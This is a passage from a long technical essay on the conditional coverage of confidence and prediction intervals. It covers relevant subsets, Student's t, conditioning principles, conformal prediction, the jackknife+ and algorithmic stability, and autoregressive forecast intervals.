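P( the interval covers θ | data in C ) ≥ γ + c, or

P( the interval covers θ | data in C ) ≤ γ − c.

In the second case the bias is negative and the intervals cover less often than stated. If the coverage always lies on one side of γ but can come arbitrarily close to it, C is only semi-relevant. The requirement must hold for every θ because Paula doesn't know θ. Almost any subset changes the coverage at some values of θ, but she can't profit from this because the coverage usually rises at some values and falls at others.

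In the two-instrument example, readings from the poor device form a negatively biased relevant subset for the shorter rule. In the uniform example, samples with a range below 1/2 form one for the span, which covers θ in one third of them. *Some Counterexamples to the Theory of Confidence Intervals* (Robinson, 1975) collects further cases. In an example that Debabrata Basu devised and Casella repeats, θ lies between 0 and 1, and the data are a random number from the same range that has nothing to do with θ. The statistician reports the lower half of the range if the number is below 0.05, the upper half if it is above 0.95, and the whole range otherwise. Average coverage is 95% for every θ, but the tenth of reports that give only half the range are correct just 50% of the time.

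Relevant subsets also occur where no ancillary statistic exists. Physicists often measure a quantity that can't be negative, such as a particle's mass or the rate of a rare process, but measurement error can push the reading x below zero. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, the usual 95% upper limit is x + 1.64. At x = −2 the limit is negative, so the interval contains no possible value. Paula is sure to win a bet against that limit, but Cousins shows that she can bet much more often and still profit. If she bets against every limit with x below 0, at least 10% of them fail, twice the 5% she needs to break even. Even if she bets against every limit with x below 0.7, at most 93.4% of them hold.

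The formal definition is easy to evade. One proposal from 2011, used in searches for the Higgs boson, replaced any reading below −1 with −1 before computing the limit. Coverage then rises to 100% for true values up to 0.64, so Paula can no longer be sure of winning for every true value, and by the definition no negatively biased relevant subset remains. Cousins points out that 100% coverage at a single value would be enough to meet the definition. The bias is as bad as before for all the values where coverage is still exactly 95%, so he doesn't accept that the problem is solved. He prefers a rule he developed with Gary Feldman, which keeps 95% coverage everywhere and never returns an empty interval, but sometimes gives a lower limit as well as an upper one. He has found no semi-relevant subsets for this rule but hasn't proved that there are none.

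Some statisticians object to the betting game. Fraser (1977), in *Confidence, Posterior Probability, and the Buehler Example*, criticises the usual betting rules and proposes a balanced version, under which Buehler's strategies lose heavily. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, think the original game is too weak, because Paula profits only over a long series of bets, while a user has only one interval. They add a market in which other players also trade bets.

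Suppose two draws come from the whole numbers θ − 1, θ and θ + 1, each with probability 1/3. The span of the draws contains θ with probability 7/9. After draws of 3 and 5, θ must be 4. If someone still sells a dollar bet that the span contains θ for 78 cents, a buyer can resell it at once for a dollar, making a certain profit on a single bet. Pawitan and colleagues prove that for a single unknown quantity, and under regularity conditions, confidence computed from the full likelihood leaves no relevant subset for a buyer to exploit. Their market argument, though, assumes that the right conditional probability is already known, because the resale at a dollar needs other traders who have noticed that the draws are 2 apart. It shows what happens to someone who ignores that probability.

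### What the t interval turned out to hide

Fisher's main example of an inference without recognisable subsets was Student's t interval, the standard interval for a normal mean when the standard deviation is also unknown. He wrote in the 1950s that "there is no possibility of recognizing any subset of cases" with a different probability. Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen found such a subset in 1963, a year after Fisher died. Zabell thinks this refuted the intuition behind Fisher's last defence of his theory.

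Buehler and Feddersen considered the 50% interval for samples of two normal draws, which is again the span between the draws. Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, extended the result to every confidence level and sample size and found a larger effect. Let m be the sample mean and s the sample standard deviation, which for two draws is half the distance between them. Among samples with |m| at most 2.41·s, the 50% interval covers the true mean at least two thirds of the time, whatever the true mean and standard deviation are. Buehler and Feddersen's figure was 51.8%. Samples that meet the condition tend to have a large s and therefore a wide interval.

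For two observations, Brown's bound on the error rate is α/(2 − α), where α is the stated error rate. At 95% confidence, the error rate falls from 5% to at most 2.6% when |m| is below about 25 times s. Brown doubted that this result would lead to better procedures.

Coverage in Brown's subset is above the stated level, which does the user little harm. Robinson (1976), in *Properties of Students t and of the Behrens-Fisher Solution*, proved that the t interval has no relevant subset in the other direction. Nobody can bet that its stated level is too high and expect to win at least some fixed amount for every value of the unknown mean and standard deviation. The samples outside Brown's subset do have coverage below the stated level, but the shortfall can be arbitrarily small, so they are only semi-relevant. Robinson concluded that a good interval should have no negatively biased relevant subsets,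 but that ruling out semi-relevant ones as well would be asking too much. Student's interval meets this standard, as does Fisher's solution to the problem Welch had worked on, which Robinson reports always has coverage above the stated level.

Casella interprets Brown's result to mean that, after a test has accepted that the mean is zero, the t interval contains the true mean more often than its stated level. Brown's theorem supports this only for very small samples, up to four observations at the 95% level. With seven or more observations, the coverage after acceptance drops towards zero when the true mean is far from zero, because acceptance is then a sign that the sample is badly misleading.

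Brown's subset depends on an arbitrary choice of the origin from which m is measured, and any other origin gives another relevant subset with the same two-thirds guarantee. Every sample belongs to one of these subsets, since the analyst can always put the origin at the sample mean. If she chose the origin after seeing the data, she would quote 67% for every 50% interval, and half of them would still miss. So she can't decide which probability to quote just from the existence of a relevant subset containing her data.

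### Bets on a prediction

Most of this work concerns intervals for a constant. *A Conditional Property of Invariant Confidence and Prediction Regions* (Hooper, 1984) extends it to predictions in problems with a certain symmetry, where shifting or rescaling all the data shifts or rescales the region in the same way. The maximal invariant is everything about the data that these transformations do not change. If the only transformations are shifts, it is the set of differences between observations, which in the uniform example means the range.

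Hooper proves that a region of this kind is safe from super-relevant bets if and only if its coverage level is stated conditionally on the maximal invariant. A bet is super-relevant if its expected gain per round stays above a fixed positive amount whatever the true parameter values are. Brown's strategy is not super-relevant, because the samples Paula is waiting for are very rare when the true mean is many standard deviations from the chosen origin.

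For the third uniform draw, Hooper's condition requires the analyst to quote r instead of the average of 1/3, and r is also the coverage of the fitted model. For the ten normal draws with known standard deviation, the maximal invariant is the set of differences between the draws, and the error of the sample mean is statistically independent of it. The coverage of m ± 2.056 is therefore 95% for every pattern of differences, as it is on average. The interval meets Hooper's condition without adjustment, but the coverage of the fitted interval still depends on the unknown error of the sample mean.

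Fisher's demand therefore protects the estate agent only against quoting a figure that her own data show to be wrong. It does not help when her sample is unlucky but looks like any other, because such samples are not a recognisable subset that she could condition on.

### Which features to condition on

Jack Kiefer tried in the 1970s to satisfy both camps. Under his method, the statistician divides the possible samples into groups before seeing the data, then reports the coverage within the group that her sample belongs to. With the two instruments and half-widths of 3 and 16.6, she would report 99.7% or 90.3%, depending on the instrument used. The reported figures average 95%, which is also the average coverage, so Neyman's long-run guarantee still holds, and each user gets a number that reflects something about her own data. When the coverage within a group depends on the unknown quantity,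 the statistician has to report an estimate of that coverage instead. James Berger's version, which Casella describes, requires only that the reported confidence not exceed the true coverage on average.

Kiefer's scheme leaves the choice of groups open, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the trimmed interval for two uniform draws has length 1/4. Grouping samples by the length of the interval gives a coverage of 50%. Grouping them by range gives 33% if the draws were 0.25 apart and 100% if they were 0.75 apart. All of these are correct long-run frequencies. The finer grouping is clearly better here, since ignoring the range gains nothing, but in general one can't keep refining the groups, because the finest grouping holds all the data fixed. Buehler had already noticed that overlapping subsets can have biases of opposite sign. Cousins wrote in 2011 that the research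 programme that includes Kiefer's work "seems not to have converged in a general way".

Cox recommended choosing by conditioning on ancillary statistics, which seems principled but doesn't always give a single answer. His definition takes the finest ancillary division of the data and assumes that there is only one, when there can be several. Suppose ten people each have two test scores, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 in the population, and the correlation between the scores is unknown. The first scores alone are ancillary because their distribution doesn't depend on the correlation. The second scores alone are ancillary for the same reason, but the two sets together are not.

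Someone who conditions on the first scores would estimate the correlation as the slope of a line predicting the second scores from the first, with a variance inversely proportional to the sum of the squared first scores. Someone who conditions on the second scores would do the reverse. If the squares sum to 14 for the first test and 7 for the second, the two estimates differ by a factor of two and their standard errors by a factor of about 1.4. The definition of an ancillary statistic gives no reason to condition on one test rather than the other. Basu concluded from examples of his own that the ancillary argument could lead to a "totally unacceptable" set of repetitions, and he eventually became a Bayesian.

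*On the Nonexistence of Relevant Subsets in Location Models* (Buehler, 1977) shows that an interval set conditionally on the differences between observations has no relevant subsets in either direction, provided that the unknown quantity only shifts the distribution and the distribution has a finite mean. The interval (1 − r)/4 either side of the midpoint is an example. The result fails when the scale is also unknown, as Student's interval shows.

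In 1962 Allan Birnbaum stated Cox's idea as a general principle: if a random device chooses which experiment to run, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been the only one. He proved that this, together with a principle about discarding uninformative details of the data, implies the likelihood principle. Under the likelihood principle, two results are equivalent as evidence whenever their likelihoods are proportional, whatever else could have happened. Birnbaum later changed his mind, and this is probably the best-known warning about taking conditioning too far.

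Error rates play no part in inference under the likelihood principle. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. If the experimenter had planned twelve tosses, a fair coin would give at least nine heads with probability 7.3%. If she had planned to stop at the third tail, a fair coin would take at least twelve tosses with probability 3.3%. The two plans give proportional likelihoods, so by Birnbaum's theorem the difference between these probabilities doesn't matter, although confidence levels are calculated from probabilities like these. By 1970 Birnbaum had rejected both his conditionality principle and the likelihood principle because they conflicted with what he called the confidence concept, which requires that a method rarely give strong support to a false claim.

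A user can accept Cox's argument about the two instruments without going that far. Conditioning on which instrument was used still leaves a sample space for calculating error rates, and a theory that required her to ignore the instrument would be hard to defend. But no general rule determines how much else to condition on.

### Confidence as a forecast

In two 2026 papers, Lee tries to make the dispute less stark by treating "this interval covers" as an event to which a forecaster must assign a probability. Lee judges the forecast by a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is smallest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the interval covers and 0 if it does not.

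A forecaster who must give the same number for every interval does best by giving the confidence level. For 95% intervals, the expected score is then 0.0475, against 0.05 for someone who follows Neyman's advice and always states that the interval covers. For 50% intervals, the figures are 0.25 and 0.5. Lee concludes that the confidence level is a sensible number to give for a single interval, even after seeing it, unless something in the data points to a better one.

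Lee shows that an interval's coverage given some feature of the data is the best forecast based on that feature, provided this conditional coverage is the same function of the feature for every value of the unknown quantity. He tests this on the well-known example of a lost submarine, in which two bubbles rise from random points along a ten-metre hull and rescuers want to find the hatch in the middle. This is the uniform example in other units. In his simulations, forecasts based on the distance between the bubbles lowered the score from 0.25 to about 0.12. Forecasts based on the length of the trimmed interval lowered it only to 0.17, because the length leaves out some of the information in the distance.

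This is Fisher's argument with a score in place of the recognisable subset, and it works well for the uniform example. Lee's advice for other cases is problematic. He says that if no such feature exists, the forecaster should use the stated level, because any forecast that varies with the data will score better for some values of the unknown quantity and worse for others.

Brown's result contradicts this. With two normal draws, a forecaster could state 2/3 when |m| is at most 2.41·s and 1/2 otherwise. The coverage in Brown's subset depends on the unknown mean and standard deviation, so under Lee's rule the forecaster would state 1/2 throughout. But that coverage is never below 2/3, so the varying forecast has a lower expected Brier score than a constant 1/2 for every mean and standard deviation. If the true mean is at the chosen origin, the score falls from 0.25 to about 0.23, and the gain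 shrinks towards zero as the mean moves away. The same reasoning applies to any relevant subset, so wherever Paula has a winning strategy of Buehler's kind, the forecaster has a better forecast than the stated level. Lee's default is therefore safe only where no relevant subset exists.

The companion paper, in which Lee defends assigning probabilities between 0 and 1 to events that have already happened, ends with a "soft rule" that one should condition on new information only when it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The rule fails in the two-instrument example if it is applied separately to each sample. Learning that the laboratory used the good device raises the probability of coverage from 95% to 99.7%, which reduces the uncertainty, while learning that it used the poor one lowers the probability to 90.3%, which increases it. A user who updated only in the first case would report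 99.7% for the good device and 95% for the poor one. Her reports would average more than 97%, although the intervals cover only 95% of the time. The rule is sound if she decides in advance whether to take the device into account and keeps to that decision.

The forecast reading is easier to defend for predictions, because the outcome is still open when the user states her probability. It works best for one prediction at a time, because a user who treats many forecasts from the same calibration set as independent will be far too sure of how many will miss in total.

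## Why coverage for the fitted model cannot be guaranteed in general

A user who relies on one fitted model wants its coverage to be close to 95% for nearly every data set she could have drawn. Textbook models with a few unknown parameters slowly approach this as the data set grows, but an arbitrary method may never do so.

### Averages converge faster than single samples

*Controlling Conditional Coverage Probability in Prediction* (Beran, 1992) compares average coverage with coverage given the sample in parametric models that meet standard smoothness conditions. With n observations, one can construct prediction sets whose average coverage misses its target by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, 1/n² or any higher power. However the sets are constructed, coverage given the sample usually approaches the target no faster than 1/√n.

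An upper prediction bound shows why. Take n draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1, and suppose the user wants a value that the next draw will stay below with 95% probability. The obvious choice is m + 1.645, where m is the sample mean. If the sample mean is off by e = m − μ, the coverage of this bound is Φ(1.645 + e), and for small errors

Φ(1.645 + e) ≈ 0.95 + 0.103·e − 0.085·e².

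Tian and colleagues give the general form of this expansion. Over repeated samples e averages zero, so the linear term drops out of the average coverage. The squared error averages 1/n, which leaves a shortfall of 0.085/n. A slightly higher bound, m + 1.645·√(1 + 1/n), removes this shortfall. In any one sample, however, the linear term remains, with a typical size of 0.103/√n.

| Draws | Shortfall of average coverage before correction (percentage points) | Typical deviation in one sample (percentage points) |
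| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.10 |

Most models have no such simple correction, so Beran's earlier article *Calibrating prediction regions* uses simulation to find one. The analyst draws artificial samples and new cases from her fitted distribution, counts how often the uncorrected bound holds for the new cases, and adjusts its nominal level accordingly. This reduces the error in average coverage from order 1/n to order 1/n², but to first order it leaves the spread of coverage between samples unchanged. She can learn from the artificial samples how large the errors tend to be, but to correct the error in her own sample she would need to know its size and sign.

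No bound can improve on the 1/√n limit in this example. If a bound's coverage differed from 95% by much less than 1/√n in nearly every sample, subtracting 1.645 from the bound would estimate μ with an error much smaller than 1/√n. That is impossible because the sample mean is the best estimator of a normal mean, and its standard error is 1/√n. Beran handles the general case with theorems about the limits of estimation.

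The word "usually" in Beran's result allows for exceptions such as the two-sided interval for ten normal draws. When the sample mean is too high, that interval gains coverage at one end and loses it at the other, so the linear terms cancel and the deviation is only of order 1/n. The cancellation requires a known standard deviation. If the analyst has to estimate it, an error in the estimate moves both ends outwards or inwards together, so the linear terms no longer cancel.

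Zhang and Politis simulated linear regression with normal errors and 95% intervals from the residual bootstrap, which resamples the model's own errors to imitate new data. The distance between the 25th and 85th percentiles of coverage was 4.6 percentage points with 100 observations, 2.2 with 400 and 1.4 with 1,600. At a rate of 1/√n, it would halve each time the sample size quadrupled. Zhang and Politis also prove that such an interval has about a 50% chance of covering less than its target, however large the sample.

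A deviation of a third of a percentage point with 1,000 observations is tolerable for most purposes. But these results assume that the analyst has the right family of distributions and a fixed number of parameters to estimate.

### Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+

Split conformal prediction avoids that assumption, but it uses only part of the data for training. The estate agent trained on 101 of the 200 sales. Two related methods use nearly all the data for every fit.

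Full conformal prediction tests each possible price separately. To decide whether a price y belongs in the 95% prediction set for a new flat with input x, the agent

1. adds an imaginary sale of that flat at price y to her 200 records;
2. refits the prediction rule to all 201 records;
3. computes the absolute error of the refitted rule on each of them;
4. keeps y if the error on the imaginary sale is no larger than the 191st smallest of the 201 errors.

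If the method ignores the order of the records, the counting argument for split conformal prediction also applies here, and the true price passes the test with probability at least 191/201, or about 95%. The drawback is that the agent must in principle refit the rule for every possible price, which takes a lot of computation. In practice she tries only the prices on a fine grid.

The jackknife+ needs only 200 fits. For each sale i, the agent fits the rule to the other 199 sales and records its error R_i on the sale she left out. She then uses the same rule to predict the new flat's price, and adds and subtracts R_i to get a range. The upper end of her interval is the 191st smallest of the 200 upper ends, and the lower end is the 191st largest of the 200 lower ends. The distribution-free guarantee is weaker here, with average coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 90%, but Bian and Barber note that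 average coverage is typically close to 95% in practice.

### The clock

Both guarantees are averages over data sets. Bian and Barber prove that neither method can give a similar guarantee for the fitted model without further assumptions. For every sample size and every distribution with continuous inputs, they construct a prediction rule that produces the all-or-nothing case almost exactly.

Their construction can be pictured as a clock with 1,000 positions on its face, for a target of 90%. Every flat gets a label from 0 to 999, with all labels equally common. The label could be, for instance, three digits far down in an exact measurement of the flat's floor area. The hand starts at 0 and moves forward by the label of each flat in the data, going round as often as necessary, so it is equally likely to end at any of the 1,000 positions. Positions 0 to 99 are called the bad zone. The construction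 also uses a price L so high that a flat's price exceeds it with probability only 1/n².

For full conformal prediction, the rule predicts the price of a flat by first adding up the labels of all the records in the fit and subtracting the label of the flat itself. If the hand then points to the bad zone, the rule predicts 2L. Otherwise it predicts 0.

Full conformal prediction adds a new flat to the data with a candidate price as its label, so the sum includes that label, and the rule then subtracts it. This leaves the sum over the n training flats, which is the same for every new flat and every candidate price. If this sum lies in the bad zone, the rule predicts 2L for every new flat.

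The errors on the training flats don't reveal the problem. For each of these flats, its own label is subtracted from the total, so their positions are scattered evenly around the clock and only about a tenth land in the bad zone. The rest get a prediction of 0 and an error below L. The cut-off at the 90% position is therefore also below L, and a candidate price enters the prediction set only if it lies within L of 2L. Every price in the set is then above L, but almost no flat sells for that much, so the coverage of the fitted model is practically zero.

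About one data set in ten has this effect, or a fraction α for a general target. The proof uses a bad zone slightly smaller than a tenth so that chance variation among the labels cannot raise the cut-off above L. For the other data sets, the rule predicts 0 for every new flat, the cut-off is near the highest prices in the data, and the prediction sets contain almost every price.

The version for the jackknife+ adds the flat's label to the sum over the n − 1 records in the fit, and predicts 0 in the bad zone and 2L elsewhere. When the agent leaves out a sale and then predicts it, the sum covers all n records, so in a bad data set all n predictions are 0 and all the errors are below L. For a new flat, the n leave-one-out rules have different sums, and about nine tenths of them predict 2L, so the interval again lies above L. In the harmless data sets, the leave-one-out errors all exceed L, which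 means the errors are smaller in the data sets where the intervals are useless.

The theorem for both methods is

P( cov(D) ≤ 1/n² ) ≥ α − 6·√(log n / n).

With α = 0.1, the right-hand side is negative until n reaches about 38,000, so the bound is uninformative for smaller data sets. It gives 3.6% at 100,000 records and 7.8% at a million. The bound needs this much data largely because the last step of the proof simplifies the subtracted term. An earlier line has √(2·log n/n) + 5/n in its place, if the clock has enough positions. With that term, the bound becomes informative at about 1,600 records and gives 7.6% at 38,000.

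Nobody would use such a rule, and Bian and Barber call these constructions "extremely unrealistic". The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every method, but it gives no reason to think that least squares behaves like the clock. It does show what can go wrong when removing a single sale can move the hand to any position and so change every prediction at once.

Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because its calibration errors are independent once the rule is fixed, so with enough of them the cut-off must be close to the right percentile. In the other two methods, each record helps to train the rules that the agent tests on the other records, so the errors can all be misleading at once. CV+, a relative of the jackknife+ that leaves out large groups of records instead of single ones, keeps enough independence within each group to have a guarantee for the fitted model.

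### Ridge regression with 500 records and 500 features

Bian and Barber simulated ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, to see whether an ordinary method could cause a similar problem. They set the penalty close to zero, at 0.0001. Each trial had 500 training records, 1,000 test cases and a coverage target of 90%, and the outcome was a linear function of the features plus normal noise. They ran 200 trials each with 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 features.

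With 125, 250 and 1,000 features, the coverage of the fitted models stayed near 90% for full conformal prediction and the jackknife+. With 500 features, it varied widely between trials and was well below 90% in a large fraction of them. Measuring coverage on 1,000 test cases adds noise of about one percentage point, far too little to explain these results.

The problem arises when there are about as many coefficients as records. The rule then fits the training data almost perfectly, but only with coefficients that change a lot when a record changes. If there are far fewer coefficients than records, each is estimated from many records. When there are far more, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the small penalty selects a set with small values, which is more stable.

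Split conformal prediction used half the records for training, so its model was unstable at 250 features. Its coverage stayed near 90% even there, because the calibration errors reflected how inaccurate the predictions were. CV+ covered far more than 90% of cases at 500 features, so its intervals were safe but wider than necessary.

An experienced analyst would have chosen a larger penalty, so this is hardly a typical use of ridge regression. But the simulation uses only a familiar method with a poorly chosen setting, and it doesn't involve a clock or an adversary.

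### What stability buys

These failures suggest that the guarantee might hold for algorithmically stable methods, whose predictions barely change when the data change slightly. Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, had already shown that stability gives the plain jackknife this guarantee. The plain jackknife forms an interval by adding the lower and upper percentiles of the leave-one-out errors to the prediction of the model fitted to all the data.

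The argument compares the distribution of the leave-one-out errors with the distribution of the errors the fitted model will make on new cases. Apart from rounding, the fitted model's coverage differs from its target by at most twice the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If leaving out one record hardly changes the fitted model, each leave-one-out error is nearly an error of the fitted model on a new case, and the gap is small in large samples.

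Steinberger and Leeb assume that the noise is independent of the inputs and has a bounded density, and that the prediction errors do not grow without limit, but they do not require the fitted model to come close to the true relationship. Their result holds for least squares even if the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of records, as long as the ratio of variables to records stays below one. It does not apply at a ratio of one, as in Bian and Barber's simulation with 500 variables.

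Bian and Barber left open whether stability would also rescue full conformal prediction and the jackknife+. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, proved that it does. They measure stability by the average change in a prediction when m further records join the n already in the fit:

β = E| f_n(X) − f_(n+m)(X) |.

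X is a new input for the jackknife+ but an input from the training data for full conformal prediction, which computes its errors on records used to fit the model.

The proof adds m hypothetical cases to the real data. If m is large, the share of them that the fitted model covers is close to its true coverage. A rule trained on the real and hypothetical cases together would treat them all alike, so the misses could not concentrate among the hypothetical ones. Stability ensures that the rules actually used give nearly the same predictions as this combined rule. The proof therefore requires stability when many cases are added, not just one.

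The result applies to intervals widened by a small margin γ at each end. Write r for the cube root of 2β/γ. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability of at least 1 − 3δ − r over the data,

1 − cov(D) < α + 3·√( log(1/δ) / (2·min(n, m)) ) + 2r.

Even with δ = 0.01 and both n and m equal to 10,000, the square-root term alone allows 4.6 percentage points of extra misses. The cube-root term is worse. To keep 2r down to two percentage points with a margin of £1,000, the estate agent's predictions could change by only a twentieth of a penny on average when the extra sales came in. Liang and Barber also give a version for methods whose predictions never change by more than a known amount ε. This version has no cube-root term, and widening each end of the interval by 2ε is enough.

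Other work improves on these rates under stronger assumptions. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) assume that removing one record changes each prediction by at most order 1/n. For ridge regression with bounded data, they bound the extra misses by a term that shrinks like 1/√n but grows with the number of features. They calculate that Liang and Barber's theorem gives a rate of n^(−1/5) that does not depend on the number of features. If the number of features is fixed, a hundred times as much data shrinks the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of about 2.5.

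Ridge regression is the standard example of a stable method, but it caused the trouble in Bian and Barber's simulation because its stability depends on the penalty. In the stability bound that Pournaderi and Xiang use, the largest possible change in a prediction is inversely proportional to the penalty, so the bound guarantees practically no stability when the penalty is near zero.

*Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) shows that, for stable methods, full conformal prediction, the jackknife+ and the plain jackknife have the same asymptotic guarantee given the training data. The choice among them therefore matters little in large samples, which is useful because the jackknife takes much less computation than full conformal prediction.

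A method can also be designed to lose less coverage when stability is absent. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a guarantee for the fitted model of roughly 1 − 2α without any stability condition, and roughly 1 − α with one. For a 95% target, the guarantee would then fall only to about 90% if the stability assumption were wrong, whereas coverage can fall to zero in the clock example.

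### Can anyone check stability?

The agent could delete a few sales, refit the rule and see how far the predictions move. This would immediately show that the clock is unstable, and probably that ridge regression with 500 features is too. Large changes are good evidence of instability, but small ones do not establish stability, because the theorems require it on average over data sets she has never seen, and at the full sample size.

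Liang and Barber report a 2023 result by Kim and Barber on the limits of testing for stability. Any such test that works without assumptions about the method or the data has hardly more power than random guessing, so if it rarely certifies an unstable method, it will rarely certify a stable one either.

One solution is to choose a method that is stable by construction, such as ridge regression with a substantial penalty, or bagging, which averages the predictions of many rules, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Liang and Barber think a theoretical proof of stability is usually infeasible for large neural networks, as for most modern methods. The user must then either assume stability or set data aside for calibration.

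### Coverage at one given input

The buyer of one particular flat would want input-conditional coverage, which faces a more fundamental obstacle. If inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee 95% coverage at every input for every distribution and still produce prediction sets of finite average length. Neither setting data aside for calibration nor averaging over training sets helps. Bian and Barber credit the result to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

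Coverage cannot be guaranteed in general because the data almost never contain a second flat with exactly the same features as the one whose price is being predicted. If only one flat in a million has a floor area within some narrow range, the chance that any of 200 sales falls in that range is at most 0.02%. Suppose a second market is identical to the first except that prices for flats in this range are spread evenly between zero and a trillion pounds. In at least 99.98% of cases, the agent's records would look the same in both markets, so any method would return the same prediction sets.

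But the guarantee must also hold in the second market, where the sets for these flats must be about £950 billion long on average to contain 95% of prices. The method must therefore produce equally long sets for the same flats in the first market, where prices are ordinary. The trillion was an arbitrary choice, so no finite length is enough. If the inputs are continuous, the same argument applies to any flat, because such a narrow range can be found around it.

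The argument fails for inputs that recur. If the agent wants 95% coverage in each of five districts, she can calibrate separately in each, as long as she has enough sales there. The argument also fails if she assumes that similar flats have similar price distributions, because she can then use sales of similar flats to learn about the flat in question.

Practical methods rely on assumptions of this kind. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, describe two approaches. An analyst can change the score, for example by dividing each error by an estimate of the typical error for similar inputs. Or she can keep the score and give more weight to calibration cases near the new input when she sets the threshold. Min and colleagues divide the remaining error at an input into three parts:

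- the error in estimating the score, which usually shrinks with more training data;
- the error from having a finite calibration set, which shrinks with more calibration data;
- a mismatch between the threshold that calibration aims at and the one this input needs.

More data alone may not bring coverage at individual inputs to the target. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) fits straight lines to data whose noise varies with the input, and to data that follow a sine curve. In both cases, coverage at individual inputs differs from the target even in the limit of unlimited data.

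Suppose the prediction rule is perfect on average, but the standard deviation of the price is £10,000 for half the flats and £30,000 for the other half. A constant margin of about £49,000 gives 95% coverage overall, but it covers practically all of the first group and 90% of the second. A larger calibration set would estimate that margin more precisely but would not remove the difference in coverage.

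Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, asks how much average coverage implies about individual inputs if one assumes nothing else. The answer follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean. For any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. If more than 10% of inputs had a miss rate above 50%, for example, those inputs alone would push the overall miss rate above 5%. At 95% average coverage, the bound gives these values:

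| Share of inputs | Coverage at each of them, averaged over calibration sets |
| --- | --- |
| At least 50% | at least 90% |
| At least 80% | at least 75% |
| At least 90% | at least 50% |
| At least 95% | no assurance |

A 95% average guarantee ensures only that 90% of flats have at least a 50% chance of being covered, and it allows one flat in twenty to have no chance at all. The average alone supports no stronger conclusion, because a method could reach 95% by covering every flat in 90% of the market and half the flats in the other 10%.

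Colombo derives a second bound from Cantelli's inequality, which can be tighter because it uses the variance of coverage across inputs as well as the average. If average coverage is 95% and the variance is 0.01, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 65%. In his experiments on four data sets with a 95% target, the estimated variance ranges from 0.007 to 0.015.

Those estimates come from counting hits and misses among each input's nearest neighbours, and the number of neighbours is only the logarithm of the sample size. A few hundred cases give five neighbours, so even if coverage were 95% everywhere, the estimates would have a variance of about 0.0095 by chance alone. The true variation may therefore be much smaller than estimated, which would make the resulting bound too pessimistic. Turning an estimate into a guarantee also requires a limit on its error, and Colombo acknowledges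 that no finite sample provides one without further assumptions.

The values in the table average over calibration sets, so the values for one fitted model are lower still. With 1,000 calibration points and a 95% target, the model's overall miss rate is below about 6.7% with 99% probability under the Beta law. Markov's inequality then guarantees coverage of only about a third for 90% of inputs.

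## Forecasts and selected models, where the same data are held fixed and treated as random

The flat that the estate agent wants to price is not one of her 200 sales, so she can hold its features fixed while she asks how her coefficients would vary with other sales. But a forecaster's input is the end of the same series that she used to estimate her model. She must hold those last observations fixed, because tomorrow's forecast starts from today's value, but she must also let them vary to measure how far off her estimates might be. An analyst who uses one data set both to choose a model and to estimate its coefficients has a similar problem.

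### A forecast from one hundred observations

In a first-order autoregression, one of the simplest forecasting models, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock:

X_t = β·X_(t−1) + ε_t.

The coefficient β lies between −1 and 1 and is unknown. If the last of T observations is x, the mean of the next value is β·x. Suppose a series has 100 observations, the least-squares estimate of β is 0.5 and the last value is 2. Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2017), in *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals*, describe how practitioners usually compute an interval for the mean of the next value:

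1. Multiply the estimate by the last value, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.
2. Work out how much the estimate varies between series. For long series it is roughly normal around β with standard deviation √((1 − β²)/T), here about √(0.75/100) = 0.087.
3. Multiply this by the last value to get the standard error of the forecast mean, 2 × 0.087 = 0.173.
4. Report 1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.173, or about 1.0 ± 0.34.

Step 2 lets all 100 observations vary, including the last one, while step 3 fixes the last one at 2. A consistent calculation would use the distribution of the estimate over only those series that end in 2. Holding all 100 observations fixed would make the estimate a constant, with no distribution from which to compute an interval.

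In this model the inconsistency does little harm. A last value far from zero suggests that recent shocks pushed the series further in the direction it was already going, which makes β look larger than it is. Kabaila and Syuhada (2009), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals*, give the average error of the estimate among series that end in a value y, where σ² is the variance of the shocks:

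E( estimate − β | last value y ) ≈ β·( y²(1 − β²)/σ² − 3 ) / T.

With β = 0.5, σ² = 1 and 100 observations, the bias is −0.015 for series that end in 0 and 0.019 for series that end in 3. It happens to be zero for series that end in 2. These biases are small compared with the standard error of 0.087. Even for series that end in 3, the bias alone would lower the coverage of the usual 95% interval only to about 94.4%.

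The bias given the last value depends heavily on details of the estimator. The least-squares formula divides by a sum of squared observations that leaves out the last one. If the analyst leaves out the first one instead, the average error becomes −2β/T, or −0.010, whatever the last value is. Averaged over all series, the two versions have the same bias. Kabaila and Syuhada show how to correct a prediction interval so that, with n observations, its coverage error given the last value shrinks like n^(−3/2) instead of 1/n. To the order they consider, the average position of the corrected limits does not depend on the estimator's bias, so an analyst can use whichever version makes the correction easiest.

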